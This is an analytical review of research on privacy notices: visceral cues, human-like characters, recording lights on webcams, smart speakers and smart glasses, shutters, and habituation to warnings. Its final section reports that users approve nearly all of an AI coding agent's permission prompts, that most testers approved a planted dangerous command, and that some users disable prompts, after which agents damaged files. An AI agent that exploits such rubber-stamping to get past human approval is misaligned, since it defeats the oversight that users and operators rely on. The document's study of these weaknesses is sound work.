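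They concluded that visceral strategies "provably affect privacy-related behaviors such as disclosure and concern", while privacy policies generally changed neither behaviour nor attitudes. They thought visceral notice would more likely supplement written notice than replace it. They did not claim that people's beliefs became more accurate.

Calo's article reports an early result in which people disclosed more on casual versions of the site than on formal ones, and also believed that the casual site collected and kept less information. The researchers varied only the design, so the site presumably handled data the same way throughout. A Stanford study had similarly found that people's expectations about the purpose of a photo-sharing site depended on how formal it was. Design can therefore change what people believe, as Calo hoped, without necessarily making their beliefs more accurate.

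The sample was also small, with 120 people split among eight versions, or about 15 per version. With two groups of that size, a difference would have to be about one standard deviation to have the customary 80 percent chance of being detected. That is around nine times the average effect of eyes in the 91-article analysis. Significant effects found in studies this small are usually overestimates.

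### The European Commission's experiment

The European Commission's research centre repeated the design on a much larger scale. *Nudges to Privacy Behaviour* (Monteleone, van Bavel and colleagues, 2015) reported on 3,229 people in Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, and Rodriguez Priego, van Bavel and Monteleone (2016) analysed part of the results more fully. People again tested a search engine, this time called Re-Search Engine, in one of eight versions with about 400 people each.

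The control had an ordinary corporate look and no link to a privacy policy. The other seven versions all had a link. Two versions added only this link, one to a traditional policy and the other to a simplified one. A third added a picture of a woman who looked like a customer service agent, with the words "what would you like to search for?" beneath it. In a fourth, the same woman moved her head and followed the cursor with her eyes. A fifth had an informal design in bright yellow and Comic Sans. The last two showed people some of the data the site was collecting. One showed their internet address, location and browser, and the other showed a growing list of the pages they had visited.

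After the search task, the site asked ten optional questions about stigmatised behaviour, such as whether the person had ever looked at pornography. Rodriguez Priego and colleagues counted how many of the ten behaviours each person admitted to, and found no significant difference between any of the seven versions and the control. Men, younger people and British participants admitted to more.

This null result applies to showing people what is collected as well as to faces, since a live list of visited pages is close to what Calo had in mind. But people could lie, and the questions came after the search task, when the effect of a picture might have faded. The researchers also thought the designs had been too subtle. With groups of 400, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so even this one could have missed an effect as small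 as the average effect of eyes.

The researchers also asked whether people had noticed a link to a privacy policy. In each country, between 86 and 92 percent had not, and only three people in the whole experiment opened it. People who saw the moving character or their own browsing history were significantly more likely to report noticing the link than the control group. This comparison is odd, because the control page had no link and anyone in that group who remembered one was mistaken. With the other five designs, including the still picture of the woman, people were not significantly more likely to report a link than the control group.

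According to the summary of the Commission's first report, which covered the same 3,229 people, a human-like character and a privacy notice each increased what people disclosed directly. The journal article found neither effect. A result that depends this much on the analysis is a poor basis for deciding whether to give a device a human-like character.

### Unwitting disclosure

Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and Monteleone (2021), in *Nudging online privacy behaviour with anthropomorphic cues*, measured whether people revealed personal information without meaning to. During the search task, people chose one question to answer from each of three sets of three. One question in each set would reveal something personal. For example, naming a celebrity born in the same year as them revealed their age, and other questions revealed their bank or home town. The researchers counted the people who chose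 at least one revealing question.

| Version | People | Link to privacy policy | Chose a revealing question | Odds relative to control (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 419 | No | 50 percent | 1 |
| Still character | 415 | Yes | 59 percent | 1.36 (1.03 to 1.80) |
| Moving character | 383 | Yes | 57 percent | 1.29 (0.96 to 1.71) |

The researchers predicted that a character would make people reveal less. Instead, the still character made people reveal more (p = 0.033), and the moving one had no significant effect (p = 0.087). They report that people who saw the still character were 1.4 times more likely to disclose, but 1.4 is an odds ratio. Of those people, 59 percent disclosed, compared with 50 percent in the comparison group, so they were 1.18 times as likely to disclose. The effect disappeared when the researchers counted how many revealing questions each person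 chose, instead of whether the person chose any. They call the effect small and say it needs confirmation.

This was almost certainly the same experiment as in the 2016 paper. The search engine's name, the four countries, the woman in the picture and the words beneath her were all the same, and people took 23 minutes on average in both. The 2016 paper mentioned that the experiment also recorded unwitting disclosure, and each of the three groups here is about the size of one of its eight. The 2021 finding is therefore a second measurement of some of the same people, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

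The measure is also hard to interpret. Someone who chose at random would pick at least one revealing question about 70 percent of the time (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70). All three groups were well below that, perhaps because people were wary, or perhaps because finding out when their bank was founded looked like more work than looking up a Shakespeare play. In the second case, the character may have affected effort as much as caution. Among the nationalities compared, Italians admitted the least when asked outright about stigmatised behaviour but were the most likely to choose a revealing question, so the two measures cannot both reflect how open people generally are about themselves.

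Above all, the comparison does not isolate the character's effect. Both groups that saw the woman also had a link to a privacy policy, and the control group did not. The link alone could encourage disclosure, since many people assume that a company with a privacy policy protects their data. A fair comparison would use the people whose page had a link and no other change. The full experiment included about 800 of them, split between the traditional and the simplified policy, but the 2021 paper compares the characters only with the control group.

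The link probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Suppose that 12 in every 100 people noticed it, which is about what the earlier paper implies. Half of those 12 would have chosen a revealing question anyway, so the link could have changed at most six choices, and the difference is nine. It could have changed more only if it affected people who did not remember seeing it. But the lower end of the interval for the still character is close to no effect, so if the link contributed even modestly, chance could explain the rest.

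### Trust and the feeling of being watched

Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues suggest that a human-like character makes people feel watched, which should make them more careful, but also makes them trust the site, which should lead them to disclose more. Trust may have been the stronger effect with the still picture, and the moving eyes may have added enough discomfort to cancel it out.

The evidence partly supports this. People who saw the moving character felt slightly more observed than those who saw the still one, with average ratings of 3.53 and 3.26 on a scale from one to seven. Both averages are below the midpoint, so people generally felt only somewhat watched, even when the character's eyes tracked the cursor. There is less evidence that the two effects cancelled each other. The two groups chose revealing questions at nearly the same rate, and the difference was far from significant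 (p = 0.71). The researchers recommend that future experiments measure trust to show whether it was responsible.

An experiment by Raoul Rickenberg and Byron Reeves, which Calo mentions, gives more reason to think that characters build trust. It used animated characters to make people feel monitored, and the people who saw them trusted the website more than those who didn't. The same character can therefore make people feel watched and trusting at once, so a designer who adds a face to warn people may end up reassuring them.

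Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues cite a study in which Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues had shoppers talk to a three-dimensional sales bot, and the shoppers revealed large amounts of very personal information. Grossklags (2011) describes what appears to be the same experiment in *Users and Privacy*, a talk to internet engineers. In it, 171 people dealt with an automated sales adviser after signing a statement that an anonymous company would buy their data. If the two descriptions refer to one study, the shoppers revealed this much even though they had been truthfully told beforehand that their data would be sold. The bot's human appearance may not have been responsible, since people eager to find the right product might have told a plain web form just as much.

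People's beliefs about who controls a character may matter more than how it looks. Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which people were more willing to disclose health information to an automated virtual human than to one that a human operator controlled, probably because they didn't fear being judged by a machine. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found about gaze. It is also bad for privacy, because people relax when they think no person is involved. The owner of the kitchen assistant may be right that no human is listening at the time, but the assistant can store every word, and employees of its maker may review the recordings later.

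The character in the Commission's experiment also displayed only a single sentence and couldn't hold a conversation. An assistant that asks follow-up questions, remembers the answers and has a pleasant personality has many more ways to win trust, so the slight increase in disclosure from a picture is a poor guide to how much a talking assistant might increase it. Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues warn that companies can use such designs to obtain more data, and argue that the answer to harmful nudges is good regulation, not necessarily a nudge in the other direction.

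### Giving a face something to tell

A face that did make people careful would also have drawbacks. Before his 2012 article, Calo had proposed that websites place a picture of eyes above their privacy policies. A review on the legal site Jotwell praises the idea but also reports Calo's worry about robots with expressive eyes and software with human features. People become inhibited in front of a face even when they know it is artificial. If such machines fill their homes, they may lose what the privacy scholar Alan Westin called "moments 'off stage'", times when nobody is watching and they need not perform. This could happen even if the machines collected no data. A kitchen robot with its camera unplugged could still make a family feel observed at dinner.

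One reader of the review objected that a human-like character directs attention to the wrong thing. The reader described an animated hostess on a shopping mall's touchscreen directory, who compliments visitors on their choices and gestures at the map. She made the reader uneasy about the machine itself, but no more alert to who else might be present. The reader also argued that such characters do nothing about the vague contracts people agree to.

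Calo's reply included a suggestion that would answer much of this. A user could choose to encrypt the data, and the eyes would then disappear. People could then learn something from the eyes, because their presence would depend on how the system was treating the data. The advertising characters that run onto the screen have the same merit, provided that each appears only when its network is tracking the user. For the kitchen assistant, the equivalent would be a face that closes its eyes when the camera is off and opens them when it starts to record. A guest could learn from the face whether the camera was recording, without feeling any particular emotion. The face would be an indicator, like a camera light, and its value would depend on whether the guest looked at it and knew what the closed eyes meant.

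## Whether people notice and understand recording lights

Many people near a camera miss or misread its recording light, even when the light is accurate. In the main laboratory study of webcam lights, about a quarter of people working on a laptop saw the light come on and reported that the camera had recorded them. When the same people worked on paper at the same desk, about 3 percent did.

### A webcam that switched itself on

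For *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues invited 98 people to a university laboratory, supposedly to study how they performed computer tasks. Each sat at a laptop with a blue light next to the webcam lens and spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing a number puzzle or watching a lecture. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam came on without warning and recorded for ten seconds. Everyone then took a short test on a printed sheet in front of the laptop, and the webcam recorded for another ten seconds during the test.

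The researchers checked in three ways whether people noticed the light. They first asked whether anything unexpected had happened during the computer task, and 27 of the 98 people (27.6 percent) mentioned the light or the webcam coming on. Next they showed a list of possible events, such as a flickering screen, a light turning on above the screen and the webcam starting to record, and 44 people (44.9 percent) ticked the light. Finally, they watched the recordings of the 94 people who gave permission and judged that 46 of them (48.9 percent) had looked at the camera.

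Each measure has its own error. People may see a brief light but think it too trivial to mention, and they may guess when given a list. The webcam recorded only while its light was on, so the recordings can't show how many people would have glanced at the camera anyway. Portnoff and colleagues settled on a range of 27 to 49 percent. The type of computer task made no significant difference, but with only 20 to 28 people per task, the study could have detected only a large one.

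All 46 people who looked at the camera did so within four seconds, 33 of them immediately. That suggests people react more to a light coming on than to one that is already on. If so, a guest who walks into the kitchen when the assistant's ring is already glowing is less likely to notice it than someone who is there when it lights up, though the experiment didn't test this.

During the paper task, nobody mentioned the light unprompted, 5 people (5.1 percent) ticked it on the list, and 4 of the 94 looked at the camera. This task is closer to the situation of a dinner guest, who is near the device but paying attention to something else. The paper task always came second, so repetition could have affected the results, although noticing the light in one task did not significantly predict noticing it in the other.

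Some people saw the light without taking it to mean that the camera was recording. In the computer task, 20 of the 44 people who ticked the light did not also tick the recording, so 24 of 98 apparently both saw the light and understood it. In the paper task, 2 of the 5 who ticked the light did not tick the recording, which leaves 3 of 98.

These numbers are approximate, because the researchers never asked people directly what the light meant. Some of the 20 may have understood it but not realised they could tick more than one event. Another nine people must have ticked the recording but not the light, since 33 ticked the recording in total. They may have seen the light and reported only what it meant, or they may have guessed. Counting all nine as informed raises the share to 34 percent.

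### A bigger signal

For a follow-up, Portnoff and colleagues designed a signal that was much harder to miss. Whenever the webcam came on, a translucent red camera symbol filled the screen, blinked three times, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking. All 81 new participants watched the lecture and then did the paper task. The symbol appeared alongside the blue light for 44 of them, and the other 37 had only the light.

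| What people reported | First experiment, light (98 people) | Follow-up, light only (37) | Follow-up, light and symbol (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer task: mentioned the signal unprompted | 27.6% | 16.2% | 65.9% |
| Computer task: ticked the signal on a list | 44.9% | 40.5% | 93.2% |
| Computer task: ticked "recording" | 33.7% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| Paper task: mentioned the signal unprompted | 0% | 2.7% | 40.9% |
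| Paper task: ticked the signal on a list | 5.1% | 5.4% | 59.1% |
| Paper task: ticked "recording" | 5.1% | 5.4% | 18.2% |

The symbol more than doubled the share of people who noticed a signal during the computer task, but it didn't increase the share who reported a recording. Almost everyone saw the symbol, but only 11 of 44 people reported a recording, compared with 14 of the 37 who had only the light. Several described red arrows or shapes flashing on the screen and did not recognise the symbol as a camera.

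Portnoff and colleagues conclude that the symbol did not significantly reduce understanding, but their experiment, with 81 people, was too small to detect a moderate change. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference in the computer task runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 7. The results therefore don't show that people understood the symbol as well as the light, though they make it unlikely that the symbol informed many more people during the computer task. In the paper task, 8 of 44 people with the symbol reported a recording, compared with 2 of 37 without it. The symbol may have helped there, but the difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.10).

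The symbol differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment can't show which of these made people notice it. In a small pilot, making the blue light blink once every two seconds, the fastest the laptop allowed, was not significantly better than leaving it steady.

### Lights with a code

Portnoff and colleagues pointed out that laptops had no light for the microphone. Smart speakers do have one, often with several colours and patterns. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes the light on Amazon's Echo, which is off while the speaker waits for its wake word. When the speaker detects what seems to be the wake word, the light comes on, shows roughly where the voice came from, and the speaker starts sending sound to Amazon. A blue pattern circles while Amazon's computers process the request, and then a blue light fades in and out while the speaker answers.

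Researchers found that the Echo sent sound to Amazon only when its light was on, though a Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload some speech without lighting up. A guest could still wrongly assume that the Echo's microphone is off when its light is off. The microphone stays on because the speaker has to listen for the wake word.

Even people who own smart speakers often don't know what the lights mean. Kunchay and Abdullah (2021), in *Assessing Effectiveness and Interpretability of Light Behaviors in Smart Speakers*, surveyed 1,006 users in seven countries, who on average correctly identified only 37 percent of the light signals. This average covers all the signals, so recognition of the recording signal could be higher or lower. Visitors who have never owned a smart speaker would presumably do worse.

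### Other people's glasses

Smart glasses make it harder to show people what is being collected than a speaker on a shelf does, because the people being filmed may not know the glasses have a camera, whereas someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up. A commentary from the University of Oxford (2026) argues that for people around Meta's glasses, the only hope of knowing they are being recorded is to notice a small flashing light.

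The consumer website Security.org surveyed 1,096 American adults in July 2026 for its *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*. Only 20 percent were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses in public, and 22 percent were not at all confident. Of 103 smart glasses owners, 4 percent said they always tell people nearby when they are recording, and 23 percent said they never do.

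People can easily miss the device itself. *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) describes interviews with 31 customers in eight cafés, where one researcher wore video glasses with a dummy camera attached while another did the interviewing. The interviewer mostly approached people who had reacted to the glasses or had probably seen them, and left alone anyone absorbed in a laptop or a conversation. Eleven of the 31 still had not noticed the glasses, and the share among all the customers was probably higher.

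The interviews also show that people's assumptions would affect how they read a light. Two dance students didn't know that such glasses could record, and one asked, "Does it blink?" Another customer would have been surprised if the cameras weren't always on. If the glasses had had a light and it was off, the students might not have thought about recording at all, and the other customer might not have believed that the cameras were off.

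More recent evidence comes from encounters with real products. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) are analysing hundreds of social media videos in which men wearing smart glasses approach women for their phone numbers. The Next Web (2026) describes a woman in London who did not notice the camera in a man's Meta glasses and learned of the video after tens of thousands of people had seen it. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the BBC spoke to several women filmed this way, and none said they had noticed the recording light.

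These cases show that people can miss the light, but not how often they do. A man whose target spots the light and walks away has no video worth posting, so reporters and researchers mostly see encounters in which nobody noticed. An informal trial by Brian X. Chen of the *New York Times*, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*, avoids this problem. Chen took 200 photos and videos with Ray-Ban Meta glasses on trains, on hiking trails and in parks, and nobody looked at the light or objected. He explains that it would be rude to stare at a stranger's glasses. But nobody asked the passers-by what they had seen, and some may have noticed the light and kept quiet.

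Most formal studies collect people's opinions of the light instead of testing whether they see it. For *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues had 15 people keep diaries about wearing camera glasses for 14 days, then interviewed them. Six already owned a pair. The wearers thought the existing lights were ineffective, partly because the glasses look ordinary and most people don't know the product, and they felt that protecting others had become their responsibility. They wanted conspicuous lights that would inform people, but also less noticeable ones that would not draw attention. A November 2026 review of the field, *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, notes that the diaries recorded wearers' accounts of bystanders and did not measure how often bystanders detected a recording.

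In *Mind the Gap*, the largest of these opinion studies, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 293 people in China as potential bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Respondents could choose more than one problem and more than one improvement.

| Opinion | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| The light is sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| It is too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
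| It is invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| It means nothing to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| The wearer can cover it | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| Add a sound alert | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| Make the visual signal stronger | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| Notify people's phones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| Have the wearer tell people | 34.5% | 59.7% |

Before answering, respondents saw photographs showing where the light was and an explanation of what it meant. The survey therefore can't show whether people would notice or understand the light on their own, and the answers about its size and meaning are guesses about other people's experience. Respondents were also inconsistent about whether the light was good enough, as 41.3 percent of bystanders rated it as sufficient but only 6.1 percent thought it needed nothing else alongside it.

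Bystanders and wearers also disagreed about how to notify people. Wearers preferred to do it themselves, whereas bystanders were more interested in an automatic alert. The American survey suggests that bystanders have reason not to rely on wearers to tell them.

Wang and colleagues then interviewed ten pairs of people, each pairing a specialist in human-computer interaction with an experienced wearer. They discussed 12 ways to protect bystanders, including a ring of light around the lens that is white for video, green for AI processing and orange for livestreaming. On a seven-point scale of how well it protects privacy, wearers gave the ring 5.7 and specialists gave it 3.9. A passer-by would have only a few seconds to learn this code, and even owners of smart speakers often fail to learn what the lights on their own device mean. The paper describes the livestreaming light as orange in one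 place and red in another.

### Adding sound and phone alerts

A sound can alert people who are looking the other way, and a phone alert can reach people who are wearing headphones. Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, explored signals for people who are distracted or cannot see a light well. Eight people familiar with the technology proposed five designs. Two used only a screen on the front of the headset to show either a message such as "Recording in Progress" or a live view of what the camera was filming. One sent an alert to every phone nearby. Another tracked the wearer's eyes and alerted the phone of anyone the wearer looked at while recording. The last combined a light with a tone, and both became more intense when the camera detected a person.

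Seven students read descriptions of the designs and imagined being in eight situations, such as filling in a form at a bank while someone beside them recorded. They rated the two screen designs poorly and judged the eye-tracking design the most useful in six of the eight situations. They disliked the design with a light and tone for general use because it was intrusive, but its average ranking rose from 2.7 to 3.9 when they imagined being distracted.

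This is very weak evidence. Bukhari and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 people but recruited seven, and they ran no significance tests. The students never saw or heard any of the signals, so their ratings show only which ideas sounded good to them. Someone who reads about a loud tone while imagining a game of beach volleyball is already thinking about recording, but a distracted person would not be.

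The favourite design also has a gap that the ratings don't reflect. It alerts only people the wearer looks at directly, but the camera films everyone in view. People at the edge of the picture would get no alert, and they are the least likely to be facing the glasses and see a light. Any phone alert also requires the glasses to work with strangers' phones, and one of Wang and colleagues' interviewees, who worked in the industry, expected phone makers to block this.

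Sound is easier to add, but wearers dislike it. One told Wang and colleagues that a sudden loud voice would be awkward while taking a photo. Wang and colleagues call this a trade-off between visibility and disruption, because a signal strong enough to reach everyone also interrupts everyone. How much the trade-off matters depends on the place. For crowded public spaces, 80 percent of both groups chose the ring of light. For semi-public places such as meeting rooms, half of the specialists chose sound alerts.

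The red symbol on the laptop suggests that a tone would only partly solve the problem. People who heard it would still have to work out that it came from a pair of glasses and that the glasses were filming.

### What people do once they know

People who see the light and understand it still have to decide whether it matters. Before the laboratory study, Portnoff and colleagues surveyed 492 Americans with webcams. Nineteen had seen their webcam light come on when they weren't using the camera, and 18 attributed it to normal behaviour or human error. They may have been right, but the light looks the same whether a video app or a hacker has started the camera. Of all those surveyed, 13 percent did not believe a hacker could spy on them through a webcam, and another 19 percent were unsure.

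With glasses, the person recording is at least visible. In the Chinese survey, between 65 and 90 percent of bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would do something if they encountered a recording. Most would avoid the camera, and between 26 and 51 percent would ask the wearer to stop. People were most likely to accept the recording in a work meeting, where 35 percent would do nothing. Respondents were predicting their behavior in imagined scenes where they already knew about the recording. In the American survey, only 8 percent of adults said smart glasses had changed how they behave in public, though many of the others may never have knowingly met someone wearing a pair.

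One experienced wearer questioned the value of any signal, asking Wang and colleagues, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?" The objection is strongest in places people can't easily leave, such as a hospital waiting room. A light that comes on when filming starts also gives people no chance to refuse beforehand. In the Chinese survey, what bystanders wanted differed most from what wearers would offer on prior consent and the sharing of recordings, and an indicator light addresses neither. *See Me If You Can* (2026), based on interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders, found that bystanders considered it essential that glasses protect them by default unless they opt in.

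A dinner guest has more options, such as asking the host to turn the camera off, but would then need a way to check that the host did.

### Why people prefer a shutter

An unlit recording light is poor proof that a camera is off, because the light may be broken or the owner may have covered it. A closed shutter doesn't have this problem. Anyone can see that it blocks the lens, without learning what a signal means or trusting the maker's software.

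People seem to prefer shutters for this reason. Bukhari and colleagues describe a 2018 study of body-worn cameras by Koelle, Wolf and Boll, in which participants strongly preferred a physical shutter to a status light because seeing the lens covered reassured them more. An HP article describes similar findings by Mary Baker, a researcher at the company. She interviewed people about home assistants and other devices with sensors, and asked them to build simple models of devices they would be comfortable with. They did not feel they could trust a recording light, and preferred designs that block a sensor or detach it from the device.

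Some people cover their webcams or disable their microphones themselves. Among the 179 people in Portnoff and colleagues' two experiments, 24 remembered their own webcam coming on unexpectedly, and 7 of those 24 now covered the lens, compared with 14 of the 143 who had no such memory. The groups may have differed in other ways, and the difference might not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons the researchers made. *From Framework to Practice* (Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2026) draws on earlier focus groups in which young Canadians who used voice assistants reported physically disabling the microphone.

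These studies measured preferences and habits, not whether bystanders notice a shutter or understand it better than a light. On a pair of glasses, a shutter would be about as small as the light and as hard to see from across a café. The wearer also has to close it. Wang and colleagues mention a research prototype, PrivacEye, that closes a mechanical shutter automatically when the wearer's eye movements suggest a sensitive situation.

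A shutter is also informative only when closed, because an open one shows that the camera could be recording but not whether it is. On the kitchen assistant, a bright cover over the lens could show guests that the camera can't film them, and a light could show when it is filming. The microphone would need a separate signal, such as a part that the host can unplug and leave on the table.

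## How repetition weakens a signal

People in the webcam experiments saw the recording light in a single sitting, but the owner of a kitchen assistant sees its light ring every day for years, and people respond less to a signal as it repeats. Researchers have measured this best for pop-up warnings. Over one three-week experiment, people went from rejecting 87 percent of the apps they knew they should reject to 55 percent. The evidence on lights and faces is indirect. There is more evidence on the requests that AI agents make before running a command or opening a file, and users approve nearly all of them.

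### Habituation and similar effects

Psychologists call this weakening habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a 1970 theory that the brain forms a model of a new stimulus and compares later stimuli with that model. When they match, people automatically rely on the model and look less closely. The theory predicts that attention will partly recover after a break, because the model fades, and will return when the stimulus changes, because the new version no longer matches.

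People also ignore signals for other reasons. A tired person pays less attention to everything, including things they have never seen before. Someone in the habit of clicking "Allow" does it automatically when a dialog box appears, whatever the box is about. A person whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast may hear it clearly and decide to carry on eating. Vance and colleagues call this last case the "crying wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because the danger never comes.

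Habituation, habit and crying wolf are hard to separate in practice. Vance and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which 81 percent of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56 percent of those people later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. That answer fits all three causes equally well. The difference matters to designers because a new look may bring back the attention of someone who has habituated to a warning, but someone who has sensibly concluded that the warning is usually wrong still has no reason to obey it.

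### Warnings over five days and three weeks

Vance and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, for three seconds, and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half rotated through four versions, which added a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also mixed in 20 new pictures of ordinary software every day to distinguish habituation from tiredness, which would dull people's response to the new pictures too.

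The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average warning drew 9.1 fixations on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a fall of 19 percent, and more than half of the fall came between the first day and the second. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by about 0.31 for a fixed warning and about 0.20 for a varied one. Fixations recovered by about 0.37 overnight. Activity in the brain's visual areas also declined with repetition, and in several regions it declined less for varied warnings. Varied warnings did not lead to a stronger recovery overnight.

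People don't normally see 160 warnings in half an hour, as they did in the scanner, and someone who only glances at a familiar warning may still obey it. The second experiment therefore measured behaviour. Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to download three apps from it every weekday for three weeks, then rank them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions that the app requested. The instructions prohibited students from accepting four permissions: charging their credit card, deleting their photos, selling their browsing data and recording audio from the microphone at any time. Students had to pass a quiz on these before they started. The researchers pretended to have no connection with the store so that the risk would seem real.

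Of 134 students, 102 took part long enough to count. They saw an average of just under five warnings a day, about a third of them for risky apps.

| Type of warning | Students | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed appearance | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Varying appearance | 47 | 87% | 76% |

In the researchers' statistical model, each fixed warning a student saw lowered the odds of rejecting the next risky app by about 2.7 percent, compared with about 1.2 percent for each varying warning. Each reduction is small, but each student saw about 71 warnings. After a day or more without warnings, the odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high, although this estimate only just reached statistical significance.

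Forgetting the rules probably doesn't explain the decline, because in a survey at the end, students still rated the four forbidden permissions as far more worrying than the harmless ones. A more plausible alternative is that students learned to ignore the warnings because installing a risky app never harmed them. Vance and colleagues reply that the group with varying warnings also suffered no harm, yet kept rejecting most risky apps. That is a good argument that habituation explains the gap between the groups, but it doesn't show how much of the 11-point fall among students with varying warnings came from habituation and how much from learning that risky apps did no harm.

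### From warnings to lights and faces

Even an inattentive user has to respond to a pop-up warning, because it blocks the screen until they do. People can ignore a light and carry on with what they are doing. This suggests that attention to a light would fade at least as fast as attention to a pop-up. It would probably also start lower, since most people at the webcam desk missed the light when they were working on paper.

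A guest may habituate less than the owner, because someone who comes to dinner once a month has long breaks in which attention can recover. But habituation can also carry over from one stimulus to a similar one, so a guest with a glowing speaker at home may pay no more attention to the light ring on the host's speaker than to their own.

Designers can't directly copy the varying phone warnings for lights. Those warnings contained text that people could read whatever the background or animation, whereas a light conveys its meaning through its colour or pattern. A ring that was white on Monday and green on Tuesday might attract more glances, but people wouldn't know what it meant, and smart speaker owners already misread most of the speakers' signals. A designer could perhaps vary the brightness or movement and keep the colour fixed.

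In arguing for visceral notice, Calo compares a stubbed toe with a stream of written alerts, which implies that people get used to experiences more slowly than to messages. The theory of habituation makes no such exception, because it covers responses to any repeated stimulus. The scanner experiment gives Calo some support, since symbols, colour and movement helped warnings hold attention. But attention to those warnings also declined, and according to the theory, the benefit came from the change from one version to the next. If so, a background that is red every time should lose attention like any other fixed warning.

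A stubbed toe hurts only when somebody has hit something. Similarly, a rumble strip makes noise only when a car drives over it, and a phone's shutter sound plays only when somebody takes a photo. Calo's best examples may keep their force because of this timing, which a face that looks the same all day lacks. A written alert with equally good timing might last as well.

Calo's claim remains untested for lights, voices and faces. A direct test would follow the same people for weeks and check how often they noticed the cue, but none of the studies of eyes, characters and lights described so far did this. The European Commission's experiment lasted minutes, and the diary study of camera glasses followed wearers, not bystanders.

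### The information in a light that rarely changes

A light that is nearly always on has a second problem, which would remain even if people never habituated. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, worked out how much an observer learns on average from a signal. For a light that is on for a share *p* of the time, each look carries

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

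| Share of the time the light is on | Information per look |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

If a light is on 99 percent of the time, seeing it lit gives only about 0.014 bits of information, because the observer already expected it. Seeing it dark gives 6.6 bits, but this happens only once in a hundred looks. An owner who knows the pattern therefore has good reason to stop looking, which is also what habituation leads people to do.

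The result depends on what the observer already believes. A guest who thinks the kitchen assistant is equally likely to be recording or not learns a full bit from the first glance at the ring, while the owner, who is already nearly certain, learns almost nothing. The formula also assumes that the light is accurate, and it leaves out how much the answer matters, though the one time in a hundred that the light is off could be the only one the owner cares about.

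Manufacturers can make each look at a light more informative by choosing what the light indicates. A light that showed when a smart speaker's microphone was on would always be lit. The Echo's light is more informative because it shows when the device is sending sound to Amazon. By the same formula, a face that never changes carries no information about recording.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

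A permission prompt from an AI agent avoids several weaknesses of a light. It interrupts the user, can name the file or account involved, and appears before the agent acts, so the user can still refuse. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. Most measurements come from coding agents, which ask programmers for permission to run commands or change files.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of its permission prompts. A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since a careful reader would also approve 97 percent of requests if that share were harmless.

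Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one ordinary approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command to see whether people were reading the prompts. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 percent refused when it came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain that decline as well as habituation. The early result is more telling, because most testers approved a dangerous command before the session had time to tire them. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their own work.

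Anthropic was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Programmers whose own work was at risk might do better, but they would have to do much better for the prompts to offer real protection.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 people who used coding agents and surveyed another 115. Of the survey respondents, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, 20.6 percent approved them by default, and 47.7 percent believed they read them carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, "So after that, I stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. The researchers suspect that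 the true share who have become careless is higher, since people tend not to notice or admit it.

Some people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. In 80 of them, the user had chosen to let every action through because, the paper found, the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how common the practice is or how often it does harm.

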